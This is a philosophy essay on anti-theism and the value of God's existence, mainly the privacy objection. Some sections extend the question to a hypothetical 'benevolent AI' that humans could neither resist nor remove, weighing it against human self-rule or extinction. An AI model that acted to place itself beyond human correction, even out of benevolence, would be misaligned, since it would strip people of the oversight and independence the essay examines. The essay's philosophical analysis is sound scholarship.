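# Anti-theism and whether an all-powerful overseer, divine or artificial, would make life less meaningful

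## What anti-theism claims

In the philosophy of religion, anti-theism is the view that it would be worse if God existed, and pro-theism is the view that it would be better. Both are claims about value, so a person can hold either without deciding whether God exists. Many atheists, for example, think the universe would have been better with God in it. The field that studies this question is called the axiology of theism (axiology is the theory of what is good and bad). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism*, philosophers often trace the field to a few lines that Thomas Nagel published in 1997.

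### From a hope to a thesis

Nagel, an American philosopher and atheist, wrote in *The Last Word*, "I hope there is no God!", adding that he did not want the universe to be like that. He called the feeling a "cosmic authority problem", guessed that it was common, and blamed it for some bad thinking among unbelievers, such as the overuse of evolutionary biology to explain the human mind. In the same passage, which the blog Creation Corner (2013) reproduces, he calls it irrational to let such a hope sway one's beliefs in either direction. It is less clear why he thought a universe with God in it would be so bad, and Myron Penner, in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, fairly calls the remarks cryptic.

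In a 2008 debate with his brother Peter, the journalist Christopher Hitchens described the wish for God as a wish for a tyrant who watches you while you sleep and keeps hold of you after you die. He called this "a celestial North Korea". The theologian Randal Rauser reprints the line in an excerpt from a 2016 book that he wrote with the atheist Justin Schieber. Hitchens used the image again, as "a divine North Korea", against Tony Blair, according to the London Review of Books' *de mortuis nil nisi bunkum* (2011). The comparison combines two complaints, that God would be an absolute ruler and that he would be a cruel one. A believer can agree that a celestial Kim Jong-il would be dreadful but deny that God is anything like him.

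In *Letters to a Young Contrarian* (2001), Hitchens called himself an antitheist and said that he could imagine nothing more horrible than lifelong divine supervision. He then added, "It would be worse, in a way, if the supervision was benign," a sentence Albert Mohler quotes in *The Rise of the Antitheist*. A believer cannot answer this objection by pointing out that God is kind, because Hitchens objected to having an overseer at all.

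In *Should We Want God to Exist?*, the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) observed that believers and many unbelievers alike seem to think we should want God to exist. He called the opposite view anti-theism. He found it suggested in Nagel and argued that it can be coherent and might be correct. He held that anti-theists must show that things would be worse in certain respects as a logical consequence of God's existence, so they cannot appeal to the Inquisition or the temper of the Old Testament God.

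In that paper Kahane treated anti-theism as a view about what we should want. Klaas Kraay and Chris Dragos recast it in 2013 as a claim about value, and Kahane has since adopted their usage. A person can accept one claim without the other. Luck and Ellerby (2012) discuss the principle that people should not hope for what they think is worse: if Jim believes it would be worse for his sister not to recover from an illness, he would be wrong to hope that she doesn't. Someone who accepts this principle has to show that a godless universe would be no worse before hoping for one. Someone who rejects it could concede that God would improve the world and still hope that Nagel's wish comes true. The claim about value is more useful to examine, since a person who hopes God doesn't exist because his existence would involve some loss still has to explain why it is a loss.

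### Four claims that are easy to confuse with it

Anti-theism is the view that God's existence makes things worse, or would if God existed, whereas atheism is the view that God does not exist. In *Invitation to the Axiology of Theism*, Kraay separates positions on whether God exists (theism, atheism and agnosticism) from positions on the value of God's existence. The second group includes pro-theism, anti-theism, neutralism (God would make no difference to value), agnosticism about the value question, and quietism (nobody could answer that question even in principle). Most combinations of the two look consistent, but it is doubtful that a theist can consistently be an anti-theist. Michael Tooley and J. L. Schellenberg both argue that this combination is inconsistent, because a perfectly good and all-powerful being would not leave things worse than they need be. If they are right, every consistent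 anti-theist is an atheist, but it doesn't follow that atheists ought to be anti-theists.

The argument from evil starts from the suffering in the world and concludes that God does not, or probably does not, exist. Anti-theists do not draw this conclusion. Kahane's *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?* gives a fawn burning in a forest fire and the Lisbon earthquake as typical evils, which would be just as real without God. Anti-theists object instead to things like the loss of complete privacy to an all-knowing mind, which would happen only if God existed and would then be unavoidable.

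Anti-theists do not accuse God of being bad, since that would contradict their definition of God. On Kahane's account, God cannot help being omniscient and does not have to do anything to know your secrets, so he does you no wrong by knowing them. But if the lack of privacy is a loss, it is still a loss when no one is to blame, just as a tall stranger in front of you at the theatre can block your view without being at fault.

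Claims about the effects of religion are different again. When Hitchens wrote in 2001 that churches and religious belief do harm, he was talking about human institutions, whose record does not depend on whether God exists. Someone could think that belief in God does a great deal of good but that God's existence would be a misfortune. Hitchens moved between religion's effects and God's existence within a paragraph, which is one reason most people still associate the word "anti-theist" with hostility to religion.

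### God, and a machine in God's place

What anti-theism claims depends largely on how "God" is defined. Kahane assumes a supernatural person who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, and who created and sustains everything that might not have existed. God has these attributes essentially, meaning he could not lose them or have lacked them. Many theists add that God exists necessarily, which makes it hard to describe the world without him that anti-theists prefer. Philosophers call the core definition bare theism, and call anything added to it an expansion. Heaven is an expansion, as is the doctrine that God has a purpose for each of us. Some anti-theist arguments, such as complaints about omniscience, apply to bare theism, while others depend on an expansion. An objection to God's plan for your life, for example, doesn't apply to a God who made the universe but has no such plan.

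Most of the literature compares theism with naturalism, the view that nothing supernatural exists. Kraay, in *The Axiology of Theism*, narrows naturalism further by excluding any natural being or process that would have the same effects on value as God, such as one that compromised everyone's privacy, because science gives no reason to believe in one. This is sensible if the aim is to compare God with the universe as atheists take it to be, but it also excludes a case that would help to show what exactly anti-theists object to. Kahane notes that it is easy to conceive of godless worlds in which people lack even the inner privacy they have now.

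An all-powerful AI, meaning an artificial system that humans could neither resist nor remove, would create such a world. Like God, it would be an overseer, a being that knows nearly everything about us and could overrule anything we do. It would fall short of God in most other ways. It could not break the laws of physics, and it would need energy and machinery to act. It would learn by observing and inferring, so it could miss things or make mistakes. Humans would have created it, rather than the reverse. If it were good, its goodness would depend on how it was built, so it might have lacked that goodness, and no one could be sure it would keep it. A benevolent AI is an all-powerful AI that cares about human good for its own sake and acts on that care. This version is closest to God, so it is the fairest one to begin with. Because it would be a natural thing, atheism could be true in a world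 that it ruled.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry for pro-theists that perhaps a very good, very powerful being only slightly lesser than God could bring about all the benefits they credit to God. The same reasoning applies to the costs that anti-theists attribute to God. If a lesser overseer would take away the same things, then anti-theists object to overseers in general, including God.

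### Worse for whom, and in what respect

"Worse" can mean several things, and people who disagree about God's value are often using different ones.

A personal verdict concerns how things go for a particular person. If you get a promotion that an equally deserving colleague also wanted, that is better for you, though the world may be no better than if she had got it. An impersonal verdict concerns the world as such. Many people think it good that a meadow full of rare flowers survives on land nobody visits, even if it improves nobody's life. Kahane thinks God's existence would probably be better impersonally, so the personal form of anti-theism is more promising, and it may hold for some people and not others. Kraay has stopped relying on the distinction because the two kinds of verdict can mix. Someone might hold that a world is good overall only if everybody in it has a life worth living.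 This is a fair concern about borderline cases, but it doesn't affect ordinary ones, in which a change improves the world and leaves somebody worse off.

A narrow verdict judges something in one respect, while a wide verdict judges it overall. A new flat may be better for your journey to work but worse overall once you count the rent, the damp and the neighbours. Most of the difficulty in the debate comes from moving from a narrow verdict to a wide one. To establish narrow anti-theism, you need to find only one real drawback. To establish wide anti-theism, as Kahane says, you have to identify all the drawbacks and benefits, compare them, and show that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Arguments about privacy or independence can support only narrow conclusions on their own.

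Something can be good in itself (intrinsically), like an hour with an old friend, or good only for what it brings (instrumentally), like an hour at the dentist. Privacy could be either or both. If it matters only because it protects us from blackmailers and secret police, then losing it to a perfectly good being does us no harm. An anti-theist's objection to a kind overseer therefore works only if at least some of what we lose is good in itself, or good for something that kindness does not provide.

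These distinctions let one person consistently hold views that sound contradictory. Schieber, Rauser's co-author, for example, rejects Hitchens's talk of masters and slaves, but still thinks that if God existed we would lack all privacy of mind, and that this is a reason, perhaps a small one, to wish that God did not exist. When Rauser suggests that people would get used to an all-knowing God, Schieber answers that he might also get used to a neighbour who can hear him making love, but would still prefer that the neighbour lived somewhere else. Yet he also thinks that we have more to gain than to lose from God's existence and should prefer it overall. He is therefore a narrow personal anti-theist about privacy and a pro-theist overall.

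### Three losses and a way to test them

Kraay's survey, drawing on Kahane, Stephen Maitzen and Erik Wielenberg, sets out ten considerations about what we might lose if God exists, including a fully intelligible universe. Three of these losses follow most directly from there being an overseer: privacy, independence and the significance of our own efforts. We would have no privacy from an all-knowing being. Kahane argues that we would also lose independence, because under God we would be subordinates with a part to play in someone else's plan, and could never be anyone's full moral equal in the way we might otherwise have been. Robert Sparrow and Morgan Luck disagree about whether a friendly AI would impose a similar loss. On the significance of our efforts, Wielenberg imagines a mother who gives up her life to save her child. He argues that if God guarantees justice in the end, she will be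 rewarded, and true self-sacrifice becomes impossible. Kahane further argues, in what is known as the Meaningful Life Argument, that losses like these would make some lives less meaningful.

To find out whether any of these is a real loss, we can write out the argument's premises and identify the one in dispute, which is rarely the premise about God. The disagreement is usually over whether being known by an omniscient being deprives you of anything worth having, since nobody in the debate doubts that such a being would know your thoughts. We can then take the best theist reply to that premise and check whether it still works when an AI replaces God and everything else stays as similar as possible.

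Rauser's main reply to Schieber shows why it is worth asking whether an objection to God also applies to an AI. He says that God does not spy on anyone, because a necessarily omniscient being knows all truths from eternity and gains no information by watching. If this reply succeeds, it does so because of a feature that no machine could have. An AI would know about you because it had read your messages and watched your face, which is much closer to the peeping Tom with whom Rauser contrasts God. So one could accept everything he says and still object to the AI. A reply that rested only on the overseer's good intentions would defend a benevolent AI as well as it defends God. Replacing God with an AI can also weaken the original complaint. If you object to God because he made you for his own purposes, you cannot make the same objection to a machine that people made for theirs.

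## Choosing what to compare

Anyone who says that things would be worse if God existed has to say what they would be worse than. Philosophers usually answer by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been.

The widest comparison sets every world that contains God against every world that doesn't. Kraay mentions the worries that people may be unable to survey so many worlds and that some pairs of worlds may be impossible to rank. Kahane (2012), in *The Value Question in Metaphysics*, adds that each side contains infinitely many worlds and that comparing their averages wouldn't help much. Some godless worlds are paradises and others are thin clouds of gas, so their average value is a poor guide to whether Nagel should hope he lives in one.

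The narrowest comparison is between the actual world and the nearest world that differs from it in whether God exists. Kahane chose this comparison in 2011. In a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tells theists that they needn't imagine God dying, or an empty void. In 2012 he described it as comparing two versions of our world that share as much physics, history and biography as we can plausibly hold fixed.

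There might not be a single nearest world, though. Two worlds might tie, or there might always be a nearer one, just as there is no smallest number above zero. It is also unclear whether a world with our laws and a different history is nearer than one with our history and slightly different laws. Kraay and Dragos (2013), in *On Preferring God's Non-Existence*, therefore drop the idea of a single nearest world. On their version, the anti-theist considers every world with God that is similar enough to ours in the relevant ways, and says that God's drawbacks make each of them far worse than it would be on naturalism. This also ensures that God is responsible for the difference. If a world with God happened to have worse weather for unrelated reasons, the weather wouldn't count against him. But this version still needs an account of which similarities are relevant and how much similarity is enough.

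### Taking God out of the picture

For a theist, the nearest godless world may hardly seem godless. It could contain a being who is all-powerful and perfectly good, and who knows every truth except the number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head. That being is not omniscient, so it isn't God, and atheism is true there. Comparing that world with one where God exists would show only whether the being's ignorance of this one fact makes things worse, which is not what the theist means to ask. The usual comparison with naturalism avoids this problem but leaves out godless worlds that might offer much of what people want from God, as Kahane (2018) argues about justice and the afterlife in *If There Is a Hole, It Is Not God Shaped*.

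Kraay borrows an image from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who described the "book" of a world as the full list of truths about it. Even with naturalism stipulated, a theist can't get the book of a world without God just by marking "God exists" false and "naturalism is true" true, because her other beliefs about God affect the rest of the list. If she believes that only necessary things could exist without God, the new book is nearly blank. If she believes that God is the source of all value, the new world may be full of stars and people, but nothing in it is good or bad. Any purposes that God gave to human beings disappear too.

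Naturalists have the same trouble when they imagine that God exists. They must suppose that God caused the Big Bang and has sustained everything since, including evolution. Many also believe that the actual world contains gratuitous evil, which serves no good that could justify it, and that God would allow none. They must then imagine either that the fawn never burned in the forest fire or that it burned just as painfully but for a sufficient reason. Those who think God would not leave anyone in honest unbelief must also imagine a world without it.

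In *On Determining How Important It Is Whether or Not There Is a God*, Mawson (2012), a theist, finds it most natural to say that the nearest godless world is strict nothingness. He holds that everything else depends on God to exist, so if you remove God and keep that dependence, nothing is left. In a later chapter, which Kraay summarises, Mawson adds two other candidates, a copy of our world without God and a copy in which a lesser deity does God's job. He judges all three impersonally worse than a world with God. Nothingness, however, can't be personally worse for anyone, because nobody exists in it.

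A theist and an anti-theist can disagree about whether God makes things better even if they agree about privacy and independence, because the theist may be comparing God with nothingness while the anti-theist is comparing God with the ordinary universe.

Personal comparisons face a further problem if, as some theists hold, having a God-given purpose is essential to being a human person. An atheist who asks whether she would be worse off under God would then be asking about a world where she doesn't exist. As Kraay points out, she could still ask whether the people in that world are worse off than the people in this one. That comparison doesn't require anyone to exist in both.

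### When one of the worlds is impossible

If God exists necessarily, as many theists hold, there could not have been a world without him. Some atheists hold that the idea of God is incoherent, which would rule out a world with him. If either group is right, one of the two worlds in the comparison is impossible.

If God exists necessarily, comparing the world with and without him raises a logical problem. On the standard account, due to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if I had missed the train, I would have been late" is true if I was late in the nearest possible worlds where I missed it. When the "if" part is impossible, as in sentences philosophers call counterpossibles, there are no such worlds. No world can then be a counterexample, so the sentence is automatically true. A theist who thinks God exists necessarily would have to accept that things would be worse if he didn't exist, that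 they would be better, and any other claim about what would follow. In 2015, Richard Davis and W. Paul Franks proposed a different semantics that makes every such claim about God's non-existence false. Kraay notes that this doesn't help anyone who wants some of the claims to be true.

Mawson points out that the theist can still call God's existence good, and even the most important fact there is, but she can't call it better than the alternative. Kahane concludes that if a strict naturalism is true and rules out even the possibility of God, an atheist who knew this could not rationally regret God's absence, however bleak the universe.

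Philosophers have offered five ways round the problem. The boldest is to evaluate the impossible world anyway, which Kahane defends largely by pointing to how people already talk. When a character in Dostoevsky declares that everything is permitted if God doesn't exist, he means it to be frightening, and readers take it that way. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and it seems we could go on calling it beautiful even if someone proved it false, and therefore impossible. Kahane also thinks that "if God had existed, nobody would have complete privacy" is informative even to an atheist who is sure that God is impossible. These examples show that people treat such claims as meaningful, but they don't provide a rule for telling the true ones from the false ones, which Kraay and Dragos say anyone who takes this route will need.

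Mugg (2016), in *The Quietest Challenge to the Axiology of God*, tries to explain how the evaluation could work through cognitive decoupling, which means reasoning about a supposition while setting aside the beliefs that would contradict it. In a cartoon, Bugs Bunny picks up a hole, throws it against a wall and jumps through. Viewers know that nobody can pick up a hole, but they set that belief aside and understand that he can now get to the other side. A theist could likewise set aside her belief that God exists necessarily, but she must also decide whether to set aside her belief that everything depends on God. If she keeps that belief, she is left with Mawson's nothingness, and if she drops it, she gets a world with people in it. Her choice of which beliefs to set aside could therefore settle the verdict before she has compared anything, and Kraay asks for a principled way of choosing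 that doesn't favour one's own side.

A third approach replaces the impossible world with a possible one that resembles it. Similarly, you might say that your life is far better than it would have been had you been born in the Middle Ages. On a common view, you couldn't have been born then, because anyone with different parents would have been a different person, so you are presumably comparing yourself with someone like you who did live then. Kahane suggests that if God is impossible, our attitudes to him could instead be about an "adjacent possibility", a being of immense knowledge, power and benevolence. Kraay and Dragos ask why judgements about a limited deity should carry over to an unlimited one. This is a serious worry wherever a loss depends on God's perfection. For example, a being that knows almost everything might leave you one private thought, and that might be all the privacy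 you wanted.

Another approach compares scenarios that are possible for all one knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of water. There is no possible world in which water isn't H2O, but someone ignorant of chemistry can sensibly wonder what would follow if it weren't. Similarly, someone unsure whether God exists can compare the two ways things might turn out. Kahane proposed this approach and Kraay adopts it in his survey of the field, but it is unavailable to anyone who claims to know whether God exists. Kraay and Dragos also doubt that it is a separate answer. "Possible for all I know" describes our ignorance and doesn't add another possible world, so we may still be evaluating an impossibility.

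Mawson's own solution distinguishes two kinds of possibility. A situation is logically possible if a consistent story could describe it, and metaphysically possible if things could really have been that way. A careful novelist can write a consistent story about an H. G. Wells time machine, but on Mawson's view no such machine could have existed. He treats the rival worldview as merely logically possible too. In Kraay's description, the metaphysically possible worlds surround the actual one, and the merely logically possible worlds form a doughnut around those. The proposal doesn't help anyone who thinks the idea of God contains a contradiction. Mawson also concedes that we can't see clearly where the boundary between the two kinds of possibility lies, that our judgements about it may be arbitrary, and that the views his solution needs will strike many as "under-motivated".

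According to Kraay, writers on the subject agree that the problem isn't fatal but disagree about how to answer it. For someone who is unsure about God, it seems good enough to compare what is possible for all they know. Those who feel sure may have to rely on stand-ins. Even if the comparison makes no sense, having a preference might still be reasonable. Kraay reports an example from Stephen Davis in which a struggling student wishes calculus were easier, which isn't obviously irrational.

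### What there would be instead of the AI

A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could stand in for God in the comparison. The idea isn't contradictory, and nobody thinks such an AI must exist, so a world with a benevolent, all-powerful AI and a world without one are both possible. The claim "people would have less privacy if there were such an AI" can therefore be true or false in the ordinary way.

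The difficulty is deciding what the world without the AI would be like. In the God debate, the naturalistic world is roughly the universe atheists think we already live in. But the benevolent AI would exist in the future, and without it the future could go in very different directions.

One baseline is human self-rule, in which people continue to govern themselves through states, elections and disputes, and no machine can overrule them. Another is a world in which a few people control powerful AI and rule everyone else. Other possible baselines are human extinction and a world with several rival AIs, none strong enough to overrule the others, in which humans have little say in what happens between them.

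What a benevolent AI takes away depends on what we compare it with. Compared with self-rule, it takes away people's independence. Compared with rule by a small group, it may take very little from most people, since they had little independence to begin with. Compared with extinction, it takes nothing from anyone, and the only remaining complaint is that it is imperfect. Extinction plays much the same role here as nothingness does for Mawson's theist, since almost anything looks good beside it. Unlike nothingness, though, extinction would be personally worse for the people it killed, because they would lose the rest of their lives.

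Suppose we give four futures invented scores out of 100, counting everything that matters, including independence and privacy. Self-rule that goes well gets 80, self-rule with great wars gets 40, life under a benevolent AI gets 60, and extinction gets 0.

| What there would be instead | Invented score | The benevolent AI, at 60, is |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rule that goes well | 80 | 20 worse |
| Self-rule with great wars | 40 | 20 better |
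| Extinction | 0 | 60 better |

Every row has the same AI, and people give life under it the same score. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the AI makes things worse, if one expects peace without it and the other expects war.

If nobody knows how self-rule would go, we can average its possible outcomes. If it is as likely to go well as to end in great wars, its average score is 60, the same as the AI's. If the chance of its going well is three in four, the average rises to 70 and the AI comes out worse. Adding a one-in-seven chance that people die out instead brings the average back down to 60. These chances are as invented as the scores, but they show how a modest risk of extinction can cancel a real advantage of self-rule. Averages help us decide in advance what to hope for, but they don't settle whether a woman living under the AI is worse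 off than she would have been, because that depends on which future would actually have come about.

Self-rule is the natural baseline for asking what an overseer takes from people, because it is closest to the naturalistic world in the God debate. Kahane's advice to hold physics, history and biography fixed supports the same choice, because it means keeping the people and their technology the same and changing only whether something can overrule them. An overall verdict on the AI also requires saying how likely the other futures are.

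The usual mistake is to change the baseline in mid-argument. A defender of the AI says that it would save us from extinction, and a critic replies that we would lose our independence. The defender answers that without the AI a small group would be running everything anyway, so there was no independence to lose. He has compared the AI with extinction when counting its benefits and with oligarchy when counting its harms, but no single future without the AI contains both. Critics can make the same mistake. They count the lost independence by comparing the AI with a future in which people govern themselves well, then dismiss its cures for disease because rival AIs would have found them too. But in the world with rival AIs, people may already have lost much of their independence.

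Arguments about God can go wrong by changing the comparison partway through. A pro-theist may credit God with final justice, which a naturalistic universe lacks, and then dismiss the loss of privacy because without God nobody would exist to have any. This compares God's existence with a godless universe full of people when counting justice, but with an empty one when counting privacy.

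## Privacy under an all-knowing overseer

The privacy argument compares the universe as naturalists describe it, where others can learn your thoughts only if you let something slip, with a universe as much like it as possible in which God exists. An anti-theist can then reason as follows:

1. If God exists, he knows every thought that anyone has, and nobody can keep one from him.
2. It is good in itself to have some control over what others know about you, apart from any harm the control prevents.
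3. Nobody can have that control over what God knows.
4. So if God exists, everybody lacks something good in itself, even if God never misuses what he knows.

The conclusion is narrow, so someone who accepts every line can still be a pro-theist overall, as Schieber is.

Theists rarely dispute the claim about God's knowledge, and some strengthen it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a God with the traditional attributes must also be omnisubjective, meaning he has total and perfect empathy with every conscious being. In *On the Axiology of a Hidden God*, Lougheed uses her idea to answer Penner's objection that people could still have a great deal of privacy if God existed and that nobody has complete privacy in a godless world either. Lougheed replies that we would have more privacy in the godless world, because an omnisubjective God would know exactly what it is like to be each of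 us.

How much more privacy you would lose if God exists depends on how you count. Davison (1997) points out in *Privacy and Control* that information is private with respect to particular people. Your salary, for example, may be private with respect to your neighbour but not your employer. If God exists, you lose privacy with respect to one person and keep whatever privacy you had from other people. This loss is larger than it may sound, because that one person knows everything and you can't get away from him by going home.

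### A God who can keep a secret

Davis (2014), in *On Preferring that God Not Exist (or That God Exist)*, imagines a conversation between Jill, who believes in God, and her colleague William, an agnostic who hopes God doesn't exist. William says that nobody likes voyeurs at the window, and that he doesn't want God to know his innermost thoughts. Jill thinks this is absurd, because a perfectly good God wouldn't publish anyone's social security number or gossip about them. William still finds the idea "creepy and invasive". Jill finds it comforting, and doesn't see how they can usefully argue about which it is.

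Jill would be right if privacy mattered only as protection, so William has to claim that privacy is good in itself, or at least good for something that God's kindness can't replace.

We can test whether privacy is good in itself by imagining a loss of privacy without the harms that usually follow. Suppose a house-sitter reads your diary, thinks no worse of you, tells nobody, and dies a week later. Most people would probably still rather he hadn't read it. This is weak evidence for William's view, because we formed our feelings about diaries in a world where people who read them do gossip, and those feelings may persist even when we are told that this reader won't. The house-sitter also did something wrong by opening the diary, whereas God would know what it said without opening it.

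Jill's comfort doesn't by itself refute William, since something can be comforting and still involve a loss. She might go further and say that privacy from God is worth nothing to her. If privacy is good only for those who want it, the argument applies to William but not to Jill. This fits Kahane's suggestion that anti-theism may hold for some people and not others.

She also argues that privacy can be a bad thing. People who sexually abuse children rely on it, and although God's knowledge doesn't stop the abuse, it makes justice possible. An anti-theist can agree with all of this and weigh it against the loss of privacy. The example would weaken the anti-theist's argument only if the abuser's privacy had no value at all, because the value of privacy would then seem to depend on what it hides. Even then, most people's secrets are innocent, and William could restate his complaint on behalf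 of a shy man who has never hurt anyone.

### Choosing what to reveal

Privacy's role in relationships is a better reason than William's discomfort for thinking that kindness can't make up for the loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers consider privacy crucial for intimacy, and others, including Charles Fried and James Rachels, consider it necessary for having varied relationships. You tell a close friend things you wouldn't tell your dentist, and sharing them is part of what makes the friendship close. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the point to God, arguing that people build trust partly by choosing what to reveal about themselves, and that nobody could make that choice with a being who already knew.

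In "God and Privacy" (Faith and Philosophy, 1992), the theists Margaret Falls-Corbitt and Michael McLain agree with the anti-theist that control over what others know about us matters, so they deny that God knows every thought. Davison sets out their reasoning before criticising it. Falls-Corbitt and McLain assume that God gives people genuine freedom so that they can develop good characters and relationships. They also hold that we have a duty to respect a person's autonomy, which means letting her own choices largely determine what happens to her. So if she doesn't want us to know something about her, we have a duty, other things being equal, not to find out. They think God shows us the same regard and lets us decide whether and when to disclose ourselves to him.

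Davison doubts that God could look away from people's private lives. On the traditional view, God sustains the world from moment to moment and cooperates in everything that happens in it, and Davison finds it extremely hard to see how God could do so without knowing everything about everyone. If God can't look away, he has no duty to, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Davison adds that people differ about what they regard as private, so God would have to know each person's list of private matters to know where not to look, and that list is itself revealing.

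Lackey (1984) argues in *Divine Omniscience and Human Privacy* that if God knows everything, he unjustifiably violates a right to privacy that people hold even against him, and that if he limits his knowledge, he can't be the perfect and final judge of all things. A theist who accepts Falls-Corbitt and McLain's answer that God can look away therefore has to give up some of the comfort that Jill takes in thinking that no abuser can hide from God.

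An anti-theist can use their points about intimacy and trust without believing that God looks away. If ordinary human closeness depends on privacy, and God can't give us privacy, then we can't be close to him in that way.

Falls-Corbitt and McLain say that if all we can do is confess to God what he already knows, our intimacy with him is only distantly like intimacy between people. Davison answers that parents who have found out what a child did often ask her about it anyway, to give her the chance to confess. He adds that she can do so voluntarily even when she knows that they know. He quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote that God always knows us completely, just as he knows earthworms and cabbages, but that we can choose to assent to this and so unveil ourselves. On this view, we control how God knows us by choosing whether to unveil ourselves to him.

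Davison shows that a person could open up to God, but not that nothing is missing when they do. The child who owns up has kept other things from her parents and will do so again. Her honesty means something partly because she can sometimes keep a secret from them, which she could never do with God. Accepting that God knows something, when you can't prevent it, may well be valuable. But a woman who tells a friend about her miscarriage is doing something different, because she is deciding whether the friend will know.

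Falls-Corbitt and McLain argue that if God observes our every thought, we can never learn that he has trusted us. Davison replies that trusting someone requires giving up control over what they do, which you can do even if you know what they will do. He says he can trust his five-year-old nephew not to eat the candy on the table even if he knows that the boy will eat it, and can truthfully tell him afterwards that he trusted him and was let down. This is hard to believe, because an uncle who knew the boy would eat the candy was testing him or teaching him a lesson, and the boy might reasonably feel cheated if he found out. Davison's view is more plausible when you know that someone will do what you trust them to do, since we do trust people who we are sure will keep their word.

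Falls-Corbitt and McLain also worry that people would find it harder to consider repugnant moral ideas with God listening, and that they would stop feeling uniquely responsible for their own thoughts. Davison answers that people who believed God was watching have considered such ideas and even adopted them, and that knowing God was aware of his thoughts would make him feel more responsible for them, perhaps too responsible. Whoever is right, neither worry gives anti-theism much support, because both depend on whether people believe God is listening rather than on whether God exists.

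### Whether God would wrong anyone by knowing

William makes a stronger claim than he needs when he calls God's knowledge a violation of "some kind of personal right". Persson and Savulescu (2022) argue in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* that no such right exists. A perfect God would violate nobody's rights, but an omniscient God would violate a right to privacy, if one existed, as thoroughly as anyone could. They call this thought experiment about as close to conclusive as one could hope for.

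Their reason is that duties apply to what we do, and acquiring information happens to us, like feeling afraid. If you come across someone lying naked in the street, you can't help learning what she looks like, and learning it doesn't violate her rights. Staring at her may well violate them, but staring is an act. On their view, we have rights against some of the means people use to get information, such as trespassing on our bodies or property, and against some of the uses they put it to, such as blackmail, but no right against people simply having it. God would choose the best means and uses. They also imagine mind-readers who learn everything about you by glancing into your eyes, which affects you no more than anybody else's glance.

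In *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, Lundgren (2025) objects that merely conceiving of God isn't enough to refute a right. For any moral right, we can conceive of some agent who would conflict with it, so the same reasoning would rule out all moral rights. Persson and Savulescu would therefore have to show that God exists, or at least that he could. If they showed only that he could, they would also have to explain why a merely possible being is relevant to our rights.

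Lundgren argues that even if God exists, he need not be violating anyone's right to privacy. The right might hold only against other humans, just as a dog in the room may not affect your privacy. Or God might reduce your privacy without wronging you because he cannot help knowing, like someone who accidentally overhears you. Persson and Savulescu had said that an all-powerful being should be able to limit his omniscience if his goodness required it. Lundgren grants this for the sake of argument, but answers that a good God would then limit it whenever knowing would violate somebody's right. If he still knew something private, it would be because a more important concern overrode the right. That would show only that the right can be overridden, which hardly anyone denies. Elliott and Soifer (2017), in *Divine omniscience, privacy, and the state*, also argue that God has a defensible excuse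 for observing us constantly.

The anti-theist can accept most of this, because the privacy argument doesn't include a claim about rights. Persson and Savulescu themselves say that people have no privacy if everything about them is generally known. They think it isn't morally bad in itself to learn what someone looks like naked, but they accept that the naked person may find it undesirable. William can likewise say that he finds it undesirable for his thoughts to be known, provided he doesn't claim a right to privacy and is somewhat less indignant.

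Lundgren also suggests that God may be so different from us that his knowledge can't affect human privacy at all. That would damage the argument, since there would be no loss to complain about. But the comparison with a dog doesn't support this suggestion. A dog is no threat to your privacy largely because it doesn't understand what it sees, whereas God understands it better than anyone. Someone might say instead that privacy concerns only our standing among other people, but believers who pray for forgiveness seem to care a good deal about their standing with God.

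### A loss that nobody notices

Rauser tells Schieber about Alex Moss, who was remodelling his bedroom when he found a note from 2001 hidden in the fireplace. Its writer promised always to be watching him. If the note had been true, it isn't obvious that the watcher had harmed Moss before he found it, since he had felt nothing until then.

Lougheed, asking the same question about God, first argued that a world in which God exists but hides is better than a godless world or one where God's existence is obvious. People in it would have everything good that God provides, such as final justice and an afterlife. Because they could doubt that God exists, they could also feel alone with their thoughts. Lougheed suggested that this might explain why God hides, if he does.

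Under a hidden God, people only feel that they have privacy. If privacy is good only because of that feeling, a hidden God takes nothing from them, and William's complaint is really about God being obvious. The anti-theist has to defend the view that privacy is good in itself, in which case a hidden God takes away just as much of it as an obvious one.

Suppose a woman talks to herself in her kitchen every evening, and the walls are so thin that her neighbour can't help hearing every word. He never mentions it, and she moves away without finding out. Some people will say she lost something, because she wrongly believed she was alone. Others will say it can't have been bad for her if it never affected how her life felt. They should then also say that a man whose friends secretly despise him is no worse off as long as he never learns of it. Many people find that too hard to accept, but it isn't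 a contradiction, and someone who accepts it has no reason to worry about a God who keeps out of sight.

Lougheed later came to doubt his own ranking. If feeling that you have privacy has value, knowing that God is looking after things should too. The victim of a horrific attack can be sure that the evil wasn't pointless if God's existence is obvious, but often can't if he hides. People in a world with a hidden God lack these comforts only until death, when they learn the truth. But their feeling of privacy may end then too, because they can no longer escape God's presence. Lougheed finds no principled way to decide which experiences are worth more, and he recommends suspending judgement about which world is better. His remark about death also slightly helps the anti-theist, because people in a world with a hidden God and an afterlife would eventually notice the loss of privacy.

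### An AI that knows nearly everything

A benevolent AI overseer can also be compared with a future in which people govern themselves and no one can read their minds. Somebody would have had to design the AI to collect information about people, so its defenders can't use Rauser's point that God simply knows, Davison's argument that God can't help knowing, or Lundgren's suggestion that this would excuse him. The AI's ways of acquiring information are also open to the kind of criticism that Persson and Savulescu allow. They would have less to object to if the AI worked everything out from how people looked and behaved in the street, as the mind-readers in their example do, but people would still have no privacy from it.

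Falls-Corbitt and McLain's proposal makes much better sense for a machine than for God. Engineers could leave the sensors out of people's homes, or have the AI delete what it records there. Davison's puzzle about the list of private matters is easier to solve, because a rule against recording anything inside a home doesn't require anyone to know what goes on there. Lackey's dilemma remains as a practical trade-off, since the same rule would protect the homes of Jill's abusers. But the trade-off comes in degrees, and people could decide before building the AI how much privacy to give up for how much safety.

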